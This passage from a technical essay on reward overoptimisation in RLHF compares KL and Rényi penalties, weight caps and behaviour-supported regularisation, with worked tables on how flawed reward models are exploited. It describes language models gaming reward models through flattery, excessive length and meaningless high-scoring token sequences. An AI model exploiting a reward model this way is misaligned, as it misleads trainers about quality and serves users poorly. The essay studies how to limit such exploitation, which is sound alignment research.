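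Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested other penalties on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. The penalties were Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is minus the log of the ESS fraction, and infinite order is the log of the largest density ratio. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on scores from a small reward model and measured quality with a stronger one that was not used in training. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, so at the 8th power a reward of 3 becomes 6,561.

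With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as training moved away from the original model, but with orders 2 to 10 it mostly levelled off after rising. Training a model to find meaningless token sequences that a reward model scored highly produced the same contrast, so the benefit wasn't limited to artificially transformed rewards.

These results support penalising large density ratios when extreme errors are likely. However, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, and a higher order penalises the same change in the model more, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty. A second reward model is also an imperfect measure of quality. Zhang's, Huang's and Kwa's teams didn't test a cap on the weights, and although He and colleagues compared caps, they had no independent judge.

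### Common errors survive a cap

A cap gives every response scored above the ceiling the same maximum weight, so a response that the reward model wrongly scores above the ceiling counts as much as the best accurately scored response. Whether this matters depends on how common such errors are.

Suppose ordinary responses have normally distributed rewards, β is half a standard deviation, and the cap is 20, which puts the ceiling 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The table compares two flaws in the reward model. The first gives one in a thousand responses a reward 5 standard deviations above the mean, and the second gives one in ten a reward just above the ceiling. The last column assumes exact fits and a baseline that never changes.

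| Share of flawed responses | Sampler | Target, no cap | Target, cap of 20 | After many capped rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare flaw, extreme score | 0.1% | 75% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Common flaw, high score | 10% | 23% | 38% | 62% |

The cap almost eliminates the damage from the rare flaw but increases the damage from the common one, because it lowers the weights of the best honest responses to the level of the flawed ones, whose weights barely fall. Flattery, excessive length and phrases that the judge scores highly are more likely to be common flaws than rare ones.

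Wahi makes the same point about distance in general. A small change to a model can concentrate probability on outputs with a flaw that is already common, while a large change may move the model in directions where the scores are accurate. So distance from the sampler alone doesn't show which methods are more vulnerable to an inaccurate reward model. Only a better reward model, or a correction to the reward such as the length adjustment from raking, addresses a common flaw directly.

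Some methods restrict where a model can move instead of how far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests BSPO, an algorithm that keeps the model to behaviour the data support. The researchers treated a reward model based on Llama 3 8B as the true standard and used its labels on 30,000 examples to train the weaker reward models that guided training. BSPO achieved a higher true reward than five other methods, including a KL penalty, and avoided overoptimisation even at larger KL divergences. This is further evidence that KL divergence is a poor measure of risk, but keeping to supported behaviour does not protect against a flaw that is common in the data.

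### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees are relative to the sampler. If 5% of the sampler's responses cause a particular harm, a limit of k = 20 allows all of the target's responses to cause it. The error e also has to be measured on the sampler's own responses to the relevant prompts, since a reward model with a small average error on everyday questions may have a large one on medical questions.

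The guarantees also describe the target distribution, which a trained network only approximates. Suppose 1 in 500 responses from the target causes a harm, and the divergence of the trained model from the target, KL(p ‖ π), is 0.01 nats. The model could then cause the harm in 1.6% of its responses. At 0.1 nats, which is still a very close fit for responses hundreds of tokens long, it could do so in about 10%. A network can also learn a general habit from a few flawed examples and apply it to other prompts, and no limit on the weights prevents this. Trainers therefore need to measure how often the finished model causes harm.

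Repeated rounds weaken both guarantees. If each round can make a response up to 20 times as likely as it was under the previous model, three rounds can make it 8,000 times as likely, and a harm that began at 1 in 10,000 could reach 80%. Keeping the top tenth of responses in each of three rounds reduces the ESS fraction relative to the original sampler to 0.1%. When e is 0.3, this raises the limit on the average error from 0.95 to 9.5. A trainer can avoid this by measuring the density ratio against the original sampler in every round, but doing so permanently limits improvement. The alternative is to collect new human judgements of each model's responses and retrain the reward model. Huang and colleagues note that such feedback reduces overoptimisation but is costly and often impractical.

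The same problem arises within a single task when an agent takes many actions in a row. If each of ten decisions can double the probability of the chosen action, the probability of the whole sequence can grow by a factor of 1,024. MIRI reports that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### The cost to rare good responses

The inequality that limits harm also limits how often the fine-tuned model can produce excellent answers. If the sampler produces an outstanding answer once in 10,000 attempts, a limit of k = 20 keeps the fine-tuned model to at most once in 500, even if the reward model scores the answer correctly.

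Trimming sacrifices the most improvement on hard prompts. Suppose the sampler solves a problem 1% of the time, rewards are pass/fail, β is 0.2 and the baseline is the average reward. The uncapped target is correct 60% of the time, but with a cap of 20 it is correct only 18% of the time. If a reliable program checks the answers, the rewards contain little error to guard against, and the cap mostly slows learning. The cap also limits improvement on unusual prompts, such as questions in a language the sampler handles badly, because good answers to them are rare.

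The limit can also make a model less safe than uncapped training would, because it preserves the sampler's usual behaviour even when that behaviour is harmful. If the sampler refuses a certain kind of dangerous request only 1% of the time, then with k = 20 the target refuses it at most 20% of the time, however strongly the reward favours refusal. Adding newly written refusals to the training data changes the sampler itself, so refusals are no longer rare and the limit no longer keeps them rare in the target.

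Capping can also misrepresent what the trainer wants. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large gain from an enormous one. If losses were also capped, it would treat a bad day the same as ruin. A cap on exponential weights leaves low weights unchanged, but these are already close to zero for every bad outcome, so training barely distinguishes a moderate loss from a disastrous one.
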